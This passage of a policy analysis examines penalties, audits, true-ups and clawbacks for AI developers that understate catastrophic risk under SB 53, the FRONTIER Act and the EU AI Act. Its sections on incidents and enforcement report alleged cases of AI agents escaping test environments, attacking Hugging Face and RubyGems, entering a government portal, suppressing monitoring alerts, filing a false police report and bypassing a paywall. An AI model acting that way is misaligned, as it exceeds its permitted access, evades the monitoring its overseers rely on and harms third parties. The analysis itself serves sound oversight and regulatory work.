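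The bill has stricter rules for developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

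Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act as a standalone bill taken from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. It was still before Congress in mid-September, when a senior OpenAI executive endorsed its audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backks measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. There is no public sign of a vote on it since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

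| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the developer's reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Attorney General, if he chooses to investigate | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | State oversight office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's act | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
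| EU AI Act | In force | The EU's AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly auditor, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |

### How often anyone would check, and what they could prove

Under SB 53, the audit rate depends on the Attorney General, who can investigate any developer but doesn't have to. Outsiders can also compare a developer's published framework with the assessments it published later, so a missing assessment is very likely to come to light. It is much harder to expose a misleading account of a test that only the developer's staff saw.

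The reports on internal use are also weak because developers need only summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, as the legal research group LawAI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report after an incident.

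Illinois's audit rate will be 1 from 2028, but its auditors will check whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. In the earlier biology example, the developer reported that its safeguards failed 2 percent of the time and assumed that attackers would get only one try. An auditor with the test log could correct the failure rate to 20 percent, which would raise the declared risk to 1 in 1,000. But if the framework allowed the one-try assumption, the auditor would have to accept it. A group that made 50 independent tries would almost certainly get through, so the corrected declaration would still understate the risk about fivefold.

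Assessors under the FRONTIER Act could fault the one-try assumption, because they would judge whether the precautions are adequate. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The Commerce Department could also order another assessment to test an earlier one's findings. These powers should raise the proof rate, although the developer would still choose and pay its assessor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But this might never happen if no catastrophe exposed the mistake, whereas a client could leave straight after a harsh report. The bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

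The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, but it doesn't have to examine every developer each year, so its audit rate is uncertain. Its proof rate may be fairly high for answers that contradict the developer's internal documents, because these are easier to prove misleading than a low estimate of risk.

American penalties for false statements are also narrower than the European ones. California, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act all exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the federal bill covers only statements the developer knew were inaccurate. The EU can also fine developers for negligence, so a careless understatement could lead to a fine. The federal bill's general ban on false statements covers only the public report that accompanies a model's release. It does not mention the confidential summaries of internal use, where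 a developer would describe its most capable unreleased models.

### What the fines would deter

Suppose a government added a risk charge to these laws and left the fines unchanged. The developer in the running example evades $90 million by declaring a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A $1 million fine is a penalty rate of only 0.011. If the authority also recovers the $90 million, understatement stops being profitable when

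*p* × $1 million ≥ (1 − *p*) × $90 million,

which requires a detection probability of at least 90/91, or 98.9 percent. If the authority collects only the fine, a developer that is certain to be caught still keeps $89 million.

| Largest fine | Where it applies | θ | Detection probability needed if the $90 million is recovered | Detection probability needed if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; a first violation in New York or Illinois; one day under the FRONTIER Act | 0.011 | 98.9% | Never deters |
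| $3 million | A later violation in New York or Illinois | 0.033 | 96.8% | Never deters |
| $300 million | EU, for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion | 3.33 | 23.1% | 30% |
| $365 million | FRONTIER Act, for a violation that lasts a year | 4.06 | 19.8% | 24.7% |

Amendments cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even with a $10 million fine, deterring misreporting would have required a 90 percent probability of detection, assuming the $90 million was also recovered.

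The FRONTIER Act's fine varies more than any other because the bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If a court decided that a false report breaks the law each day it stays on the developer's website, a developer that took a year to correct it could be fined $365 million. If the court treated publication as a single act, the fine would be $1 million. The bill does not specify which reading applies to false statements, and a developer's lawyers would argue for the second.

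The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. If it fined the $10 billion developer a tenth of the maximum, or $30 million, the detection probability would have to be 75 percent even with the $90 million recovered. It would also have to be 75 percent for a developer with a turnover of $1 billion that was fined the full 3 percent.

Several violations could add up to a larger fine. But the earlier calculation, with a detection probability of 0.3 and the $90 million recovered, gave a minimum penalty of $210 million, which would take 210 separate violations at $1 million each. Section 22757.15 doesn't specify how to count violations, so one understated assessment might count once, or once for each false claim in it.

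### Costs beyond the fine

A developer caught misreporting would also face costs that these laws don't set. The $210 million penalty that the honesty condition requires is about half a percent of the assets of the company with $40 billion. If its shares are worth roughly as much as its assets, a half-percent fall in their price would cost its shareholders as much as the penalty. Slemrod and Hanlon's research on tax shelters suggests that such a fall is plausible. Losing contracts would have a similar effect, since $210 million is about 2 percent of a year's sales for a developer that sells $10 billion a year.

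A company that sells shares to the public can also be sued by investors who relied on misleading statements. A September 2026 explainer published by CNA lists other federal disclosure rules and enforcement powers. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes false claims about its safeguards, and the Justice Department can use fraud laws. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

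An order to stop using a model could cost a developer more than any other consequence. The $10 billion developer sells about $27 million a day, so eight days without sales would cost it $219 million in revenue, though less in profit. Courts would be unlikely to order this for a false report alone. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce the developer's reporting duties, which would normally mean correcting the report. A suspension would require the Commerce Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

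These consequences may well deter developers more than a $1 million fine, but an authority can't rely on them. They depend on publicity, so a mistaken accusation could hurt an honest developer, while a dishonest one could lose nothing if its understatement is too technical to explain easily. Unhappy customers may also have no better developer to switch to. OpenAI made a similar point when California sued it in November, saying that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem.

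### The allegation about OpenAI's missing assessments

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 concerns documents that OpenAI did not publish. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused the company of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the law requires. The framework committed the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would assign the model one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine the precautions to take. According to Forlini, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra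 in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI did publish assessments of the models under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. The Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

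Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the newer framework bound OpenAI to publish tiers or only described work it does elsewhere. No court or regulator has publicly decided this question. A watchdog had earlier accused OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in February. OpenAI disputed that accusation too, saying its safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in the Preparedness Framework.

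If the Midas Project is right, the violations were likely to be detected because the evidence is public. The largest fine for three violations would be $3 million. But the allegation doesn't show that OpenAI estimated any risk too low. OpenAI could have worked out accurate tiers without publishing them, or it may never have worked them out. A developer under a risk charge could gain from either. If it published no estimate of loss-of-control risk, an auditor would have no figure to disprove. A risk charge would therefore need a default figure for developers that declare none, set high enough that they always do better by declaring.

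### Incidents that came out late

Several incidents in 2026 tested how quickly developers disclose that a model has escaped their control. In May, according to LawAI, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reportedly informed the government only in September, and news outlets had covered the incident by 23 September. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

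OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and also reported it to the EU's AI Office. LawAI says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the office and hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report either incident. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in terms of harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" appears to mean physical things. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act also may not cover models that developers use only internally, and an internal model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

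California law would probably not have required developers to report any of these incidents. LawAI points out that under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Illinois law has the same condition. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt no one, so it would cover many more incidents.

Shorter deadlines solve only part of the problem, because under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after the event. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore has longer to report, and may never have to. LawAI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't benefit from poor monitoring.

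In the Hugging Face case, the third-party report came from the victim. Victims are a patchy source, since they may not notice an intrusion or know whose agent was responsible. Outside researchers have found further incidents, but apparently not most of them. When California questioned OpenAI, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. The figure is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

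A risk declaration would depend heavily on figures like this one. If a developer estimated the chance of a catastrophic escape from the escapes it had made public, and those were a quarter of the total, its estimate would be about four times too low even if its other judgments were sound.

### What enforcement there has been

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few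 dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to share information. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can use it against misleading statements about safety without relying on SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents. The fines are even smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far larger if the court counted every misleading communication separately.

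The other remedies matter more. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state also wants injunctions and disgorgement of any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. For a risk charge, disgorgement would work roughly like a true-up. It would take back the $90 million, so the fine would only have to make up for the cases nobody proves. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

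Only the state can sue for penalties under SB 53 and the Illinois act, but private groups can sometimes sue under California's unfair competition law. In November, four nonprofits used that law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than money. It alleges, among other incidents, that one AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These allegations are also untested, and private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that the conduct caused them to lose money or property.

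There are no publicly known fines under SB 53 or Article 101 of the EU AI Act. Both are too new for the lack of fines to show that they don't work, but developers so far have no past penalties from which to judge how likely misreporting is to be detected.

### What outside reviewers have been able to check

Some developers have invited outsiders to review their risk reports without a law requiring it. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument.

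Such a review can catch weak reasoning and missing evidence, but it would be a poor check on a declared probability. A reviewer could fairly describe both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as very low, but the difference between them is worth $90 million a year in the running example. To support a risk charge, reviewers would have to give their own range of probabilities, so that an authority could investigate any declaration below it.

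An invited reviewer also depends on the developer for access and can't compel it to hand over documents, and the developer can choose not to invite the reviewer back. Anthropic owed no charge on its report, so the review is weak evidence of how open a company would be if a higher risk estimate cost it money. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen assessors' position by giving them a right to records and requiring them to disclose any material limit on their access.

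### Whether penalties should stay light

SB 53's small fines make more sense if its purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating information about AI risks for later policies. A frank account of 80 escapes serves that purpose much better than a few million dollars in fines.

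Heavy fines could reduce that information by leading developers to run fewer tests or describe their results more vaguely. SB 53 has an additional weakness because it largely enforces promises that developers write for themselves. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune* that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them. If breaking a promise cost $210 million instead of $1 million, a sensible lawyer would advise the developer not to promise tiers.

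NPR notes that California based its allegations against OpenAI partly on the company's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude from this that it's safer to publish less.

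Light fines have not clearly produced candour either. California learned about the 80 losses of control after it began investigating, and it still says that OpenAI has withheld the details. Under the European Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, yet the company apparently left out the RubyGems incident. Legal uncertainty may explain that omission better than fear of a fine. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's sales for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion. If an accurate report would delay a release by even a day, the fine gives the developer almost no reason to file it.

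The argument for leniency is much stronger for incidents and honest mistakes than for statements the developer knew were false, and a law can treat the two differently. LawAI suggests a safe harbour, like the one in aviation, that would protect companies from sanctions when they report incidents. An authority could also penalise proven deliberate falsehoods in proportion to the charge evaded, and treat developers more leniently if they correct their own declarations. A developer would then risk much more by hiding an escape in its risk estimate than by reporting it.

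This division only works if the authority can tell whether a developer hid an incident or never noticed it. LawAI recommends that California gain the power to compel records and testimony and to use outside experts to examine the systems involved. It also recommends requiring developers to preserve evidence of each incident for five years. Under the current law, a developer that kept no logs could truthfully say it had nothing to report.

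## True-ups and clawbacks when later evidence shows understatement

Evidence that a developer understated its risk may take years to appear. An engineer may leave and publish a test result that the company kept secret, or an outside laboratory may find a flaw that was in the safeguards from the start. By then the authority has accepted the declarations, and the developer may have spent the money it saved. A true-up lets the authority reopen those years and collect the amount the developer underpaid.

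### Collecting four years of missing charges

Suppose the developer in the running example declares 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 four years in a row, and so pays $10 million instead of $100 million at the start of each year. At the end of the fourth year, a former employee gives the authority a board paper that predates all four declarations and puts the risk at 1 in 1,000.

The board paper is the trigger, the event that entitles the authority to reopen a declaration. The authority then recalculates the risk for each year from what the developer knew at the time, which gives 1 in 1,000 for all four. It checks how many of those years the law still allows it to reopen. If the answer is all four, it adds interest, because the developer has had the use of the money. At 5 percent a year, the bill is:

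| Year | Charge underpaid | Years of interest | Owed at the end of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 4 | $109.4 million |
| 2 | $90 million | 3 | $104.2 million |
| 3 | $90 million | 2 | $99.2 million |
| 4 | $90 million | 1 | $94.5 million |
| Total | $360 million | | $407.3 million |

Last of all, the authority decides whether to add a penalty, which should depend on why the declarations were too low.

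Paying the $407 million only cancels the developer's gain, because that is what it would now have if it had put each year's $90 million in an account earning 5 percent. With a true-up alone, θ is zero, which deters understatement only if detection is certain. If the probability of detection is 0.3, the developer expects to come out $285 million ahead. Removing that expected gain takes a penalty of $950 million on top of the true-up, which is the honesty condition's θ of 2.33 applied to the $407 million. If the law applies the penalty rate to the $360 million without interest, θ has to be 2.64.

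The authority should also charge at least as much interest as the developer would pay to raise the money elsewhere. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), the rate on unpaid tax from October 2026 is 7 percent, or 9 percent for large corporate underpayments. At 9 percent, compounded yearly, the developer would owe $449 million. But a fast-growing start-up may have to offer investors a return of 15 percent, and at that rate the four payments are worth $517 million to it. It could gain from understating its risk even if it knew the authority would catch it, because the unpaid money would amount to a cheap loan.

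### Reopening old years instead of raising penalties

The power to reopen old years can raise the probability of detecting an understatement without extra audits. Suppose auditors examine the developer every year and prove an existing understatement three times in ten, and proving one lets them reopen every declaration still within the time limit. If they miss an understatement this year, they may still catch it next year or the year after.

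| Yearly audits that can reach a declaration | Chance that at least one succeeds | Lowest θ that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.03 |

With a six-year limit, even the 20 percent American penalty for negligence would be enough.

These figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of detecting the understatement. If auditors fail because the developer keeps no log of its safeguard tests, they will probably fail for the same reason every year, and the detection probability will stay near 30 percent however long the limit is. The table also assumes that the developer goes on understating its risk. If it stops, an audit that finds this year's declaration honest gives the auditors little reason to look at older ones.

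In American tax law, Section 6501 of the *Internal Revenue Code* normally gives the IRS three years from the filing of a return to claim more tax. The IRS has six years if the taxpayer left out income worth more than 25 percent of what she declared, and there is no limit if she filed a false return to evade tax or filed none at all. The IRS can ask for more time, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that helps taxpayers, says she may refuse.

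Under the same rules, if a developer's true risk was 1 in 1,000 and it declared 1 in 10,000, it would have left out nine times what it declared, and the authority would have at least six years to reopen the declaration. If it had declared 1 in 1,250, it would have left out exactly 25 percent of what it declared, and the authority could not reopen the declaration after three years unless it could prove intent.

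A time limit on auditing old returns gives evaders a reason to alternate between lying and honesty. An audit that finds hidden income this year often leads examiners to check earlier years, so someone who hid a lot last year has more to lose from an audit now. She does best to file honestly until the old return is out of reach, and can then start evading again. Total American tax evasion between 1947 and 1993 broadly fit this pattern. Evasion was lower in years when undiscovered evasion from earlier years was large compared with current income, although the evasion figures are rough.

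An AI developer could do the same by understating the risk of one model and then declaring honestly for a few years. To prevent this, the authority can include some old declarations in each year's random checks. It can also re-examine the previous declaration whenever a developer's declared risk jumps without a new model to explain it. Both checks require old records, and LawAI's proposal that developers keep evidence of incidents for five years would not cover the last year of a six-year limit.

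### Industries that settle up afterwards

In the United States, the premium for workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work, depends on the employer's payroll and how dangerous each job is. The employer first pays a premium based on estimated payroll. After the policy ends, the insurer checks the payroll records and bills or refunds the difference. For example, a roofing firm that pays $10 for every $100 of wages and expects a payroll of $500,000 pays $50,000 at first, and another $30,000 if its payroll turns out to be $800,000.

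Nobody treats an employer's low estimate of its annual wages as misconduct, because the employer couldn't have known the total in advance, and its tax filings make the final figure easy to check. An AI authority could settle the measurable parts of a declaration in the same way, such as how many people used a model or how much computing it did. Some cheating would remain, since developers could misdescribe what their customers do, just as employers can describe roofers as office staff.

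Owners of American nuclear plants can owe a retrospective premium, but it is charged after a costly accident and doesn't correct anyone's declaration. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every owner pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With 95 reactors, this raises up to about $15 billion, and a court can add up to 5 percent more if that isn't enough. The American Nuclear Society notes that owners would pay in annual instalments. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover available then.

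The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that when a nuclear accident causes more damage than the reactor's insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally. An accident that caused $5 billion of damage would cost about $47 million per reactor, including the damaged one. A plant that had understated its risk would therefore pay the same as one that had reported it honestly.

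Sharing the bill does give each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear companies inspect one another through an industry institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them on to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of its two top executives. Trout attributes the arrangement's success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation. Eight AI developers sharing the same $4.5 billion excess would each owe $563 million, giving them a much stronger financial reason to watch one another. But they are also fierce rivals and would be reluctant to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories.

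The European Union's emissions trading scheme comes closer to a true-up with a penalty. Each September, companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted the year before. A company that hands in too few must pay €100 for each missing tonne and still supply the missing allowances, and its government publishes its name. If an allowance costs €80, θ is 1.25, and the penalty removes the gain from cheating when the detection probability is at least 44 percent.

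In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this automatic fine doesn't apply to a company whose emissions report turns out to be too low. Nordzucker, a German sugar producer, had reported 40,288 tonnes of emissions from a steam generator for 2005. An independent verifier approved the report, and the company handed in its allowances on time. The German authority then found that the report left out 2,673 tonnes from drying sugar-beet pulp. A ministry letter had told the industry that some drying equipment fell outside the scheme. Nordzucker supplied the missing allowances, but the authority also fined it €106,920, at the rate then of €40 a tonne.

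The court decided that the automatic fine applied only to companies that handed in fewer allowances than their approved reports required. A company acting in good faith couldn't foresee what later checks would find. National authorities could still penalise a false report, but they had to consider whether the company had been honest or fraudulent.

A risk charge could follow the same division. The developer would owe the true-up whenever it had declared less risk than its own evidence supported, while the penalty would depend on its conduct. An auditor's approval should protect the developer from a penalty only for facts the developer showed the auditor. Otherwise developers would gain by showing auditors as little as possible.

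### Taking back executives' pay

The company pays a true-up, and by then the executive who approved the low figure may have collected several bonuses and left. A clawback recovers some of that pay from the executive. Under Rule 10D-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a company listed on an American stock exchange that has to correct its accounts must recover the extra incentive pay its executives received because of the wrong figures over the previous three financial years. It must do so even if the executives were not at fault, and it may not compensate them for the loss.

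British rules that took effect in 2015 reach further back, requiring banks to be able to reclaim bankers' bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. The grounds include misbehaviour or serious error by the banker and a serious failure of risk management in her bank or business unit. These grounds suit a risk declaration better than the American ground, because a developer that underpaid its risk charge by $90 million on sales of $10 billion might never have to correct its accounts.

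Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found in 2012 that American companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks that the law did not yet require. Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin reported a similar improvement in 2013. They also found that investors reacted more strongly to the companies' profit figures, which suggests that investors trusted those figures more. But companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily may have been tightening their reporting anyway. In 2015 Chan and colleagues found that, after adoption, managers shifted from adjusting the accounts to adjusting the business itself to reach their targets.

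A fall in corrections could mean fewer errors or less willingness to admit them. In an experiment Jonathan Pyzoha published in 2015, financial executives with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to agree to correct old accounts, though a high-quality auditor reduced their reluctance. Executives at an AI developer would have the same reason to resist a correction if it cost them their bonuses, so the authority, not the company, should decide whether a declaration was too low.

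Shares matter more than bonuses at most AI companies. Suppose an executive receives a bonus of 1 percent of profits and also owns 1 percent of the company. Evading $90 million a year adds $900,000 to her annual bonus. If investors value the company at 20 times its profits, it also adds $1.8 billion to the company's value and $18 million to the value of her shares. Rule 10D-1 would cover the bonus, but it would cover the shares only if she had received them for meeting a financial target, such as a profit or a share price, and not for staying at the company.

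An executive who still owns her shares when the understatement is discovered will probably lose her $18 million gain anyway, because the price will fall. If she sells first, recovering the gain would mean estimating, years later, how much of the price was due to the understatement, and she may have spent the money by then. It would be simpler to hold back some of the shares of anyone who signs a risk declaration until the time limit for reopening it has passed, and to cancel them if the signer concealed evidence. A six-year wait would be a serious burden for someone who expects to change jobs after two. The rule shouldn't cover the staff who run the tests, because it might make their reports less frank.

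### What should reopen a declaration

A developer isn't equally responsible for every form of new evidence, so the authority has to ask what the developer knew, or should have known, when it filed.

| What comes to light | Past years | Interest and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A test result that the developer concealed | Recalculate from the date it had the result | Interest and full penalty |
| A result that it had but misread or mislaid | Recalculate from the same date | Interest, and a light penalty for carelessness |
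| A bad result from a later test that the rules had required earlier | Recalculate from the date the test was due | Interest, and a penalty if it skipped the test on purpose |
| A bad result from a later test that nobody had required | Leave alone, and raise the charge from now on | None |
| An incident | Audit first, then treat what the audit finds as above | Depends on the audit |
| A change in scientific opinion | Leave alone, and raise the charge from the next declaration | None |

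An incident should always lead to an audit, even if it did little damage. Trout proposes special liability rules for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses", and such near misses would also be a good trigger for a risk charge. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and somebody stops it in time, the authority should check the developer's logs for earlier warnings. The escape alone doesn't prove that the developer declared too low a risk, because events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 sometimes happen.

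Once people know that something went wrong, they find it hard to accept that a low risk estimate may have been reasonable. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others saw similar evidence after being told a flood had happened, and most of them thought the city had been negligent not to take the precautions. Telling people about this hindsight bias and urging them to resist it made no significant difference.

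A better safeguard is to hide the outcome from the people who judge the declaration. Each developer would file its evidence with its declaration, and the authority would seal a copy. If the authority later reopened the case, a panel that hadn't heard about the incident would estimate the risk from the sealed file. The authority could mix in other developers' files so that the panel couldn't guess which case had been reopened. Hiding the outcome would be difficult after a famous incident, but panel members could at least give their estimates before learning which company the file came from.

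The American tax code has a rule that could be adapted for developers that disclose a worrying result and explain why they discount it. The IRS has six years instead of three to assess more tax when a taxpayer leaves enough income out of her total, but income generally doesn't count toward that threshold if her return described it clearly enough for the IRS to understand it. Under a similar rule, a developer that reported an alarming test and its reasons for discounting it would face no penalties, and the authority would have three years to disagree. A developer that left the test out would not have these protections.

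There is an argument for charging developers even for risks that nobody knew about. The public bore the risk even without knowing it, and by Pigou's reasoning the business that created it should pay. Developers that expected such bills would also have a reason to look for unknown dangers before someone else found them. But a bill for a past year can't make anyone more careful in that year, and few outsiders can find a flaw that the developer has missed.

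If an authority did reopen honest estimates, it would have to pay refunds as well. Suppose a developer thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. It declares the average, 5.5 in 10,000, and pays $55 million. A later test settles which risk is right, so the correct charge is either $100 million or $10 million. If the authority collects the extra $45 million after bad news and returns $45 million after good news, the developer pays the right amount on average. If the authority never gives refunds, running the test costs the developer an average of $22.5 million.

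### When looking for problems becomes expensive

Suppose a developer has honestly declared a risk of 1 in 10,000 for four years and is considering a new test that could show the risk to be 1 in 1,000. If the authority charged for risks the developer hadn't known about, a bad result would cost the developer $407 million in back payments. Without the test, the developer would owe that money only if someone else proved the higher risk. If the probability of that were 0.3, the expected cost would be $122 million. Finding the higher risk through its own test would therefore cost the developer $285 million more on average than waiting for others to find it, so its lawyers might well advise against the test.

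If the authority doesn't revise past years' charges after a voluntary test, the developer avoids this $285 million penalty for testing. Its charge would still be $90 million a year higher until it fixed the fault, so a developer that expected a bad result would still have a reason not to test. The authority can deal with that by listing the tests every developer must run, with dates, and charging a developer that skips one as if it had failed. In the earlier biology example, a developer that didn't test its safeguards would pay as though they failed 20 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, so it would save nothing by skipping the test.

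The list can't include tests for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and those tests may be the most valuable. The authority has to rely on developers being curious enough to look for such dangers, and at best it can avoid penalizing them for looking.

### Charging less when a developer comes forward

A developer that already knows it has understated its risk needs a reason to say so. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a discount the authority can offer without weakening deterrence. In their model, someone who has caused harm faces a probability *p* that the authority will examine her, and a sanction *s* if it does. If she reports herself, she pays a smaller amount *r* for certain. She will come forward if

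*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Setting *r* equal to *p* × *s* persuades her to report without giving her more reason to commit the harmful act, because she expects to pay as much for it as before. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine people who have already confessed. A cautious person would even pay slightly more than *p* × *s* to avoid the uncertainty.

For the developer that understated its risk for four years, *s* is the $407 million true-up plus the $950 million penalty, or about $1.36 billion. With *p* at 0.3, *r* is $407 million. The authority can therefore waive the entire penalty for a developer that comes forward, as long as it collects the full true-up with interest.

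This works only because the penalty was high enough to begin with. If the largest penalty were California's $1 million, staying silent would cost the developer about $122 million on average, so it would confess only if the authority waived 70 percent of the true-up. Other developers would learn to understate their risk, confess later and keep most of the money. In general, *r* has to be at least as large as the evaded charge, or understatement is profitable, and no larger than *p*(1 + θ) times that charge, or nobody confesses. Both are possible only if *p*(1 + θ) is at least 1, which is the honesty condition again, so a discount for self-reporting can't make up for a penalty that is too low.

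The discount also has to shrink as evidence grows. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, a criminal who confesses when the police know almost nothing should receive a much larger reduction than one who confesses when they have nearly solved the case. If a whistleblower has already given the authority enough evidence to raise the chance of proof to 0.8, a developer that comes forward should pay about $1.09 billion, not $407 million. Otherwise it could understate its risk every year, confess only when the auditors were getting close, and never owe more than the true-up. If the discount shrinks, a developer that suspects an employee is about to talk has good reason to report first.

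Some developers would stay silent even with the right discount. One that knew its records were unusually thin might put its chance of detection at 0.1 and expect to lose only $136 million by saying nothing. Kaplow and Shavell also note that people can't report violations they don't know about, as when a firm doesn't realise one of its chemicals is on a list of toxic substances. They add that actual discounts are often modest even when punishment is far from certain, so larger ones would probably bring in more reports.

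In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the main benefit of self-reporting is cheaper enforcement, but an authority with eight developers to audit would save little. It would gain more from hearing about a problem early. Kaplow and Shavell mention in passing that promptly reporting a toxic spill can help limit the damage. Similarly, if a developer admits that its safeguards fail ten times as often as it declared, everyone has a chance to fix them before an attacker gets through.

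The authority should offer the discount permanently rather than hold occasional amnesties. An amnesty that clears a developer's past understatements leaves it with less to lose from the next audit, and so less reason to be cautious. A developer that expects another amnesty has even less reason to declare honestly in the meantime.

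## Penalising understatement after a catastrophe

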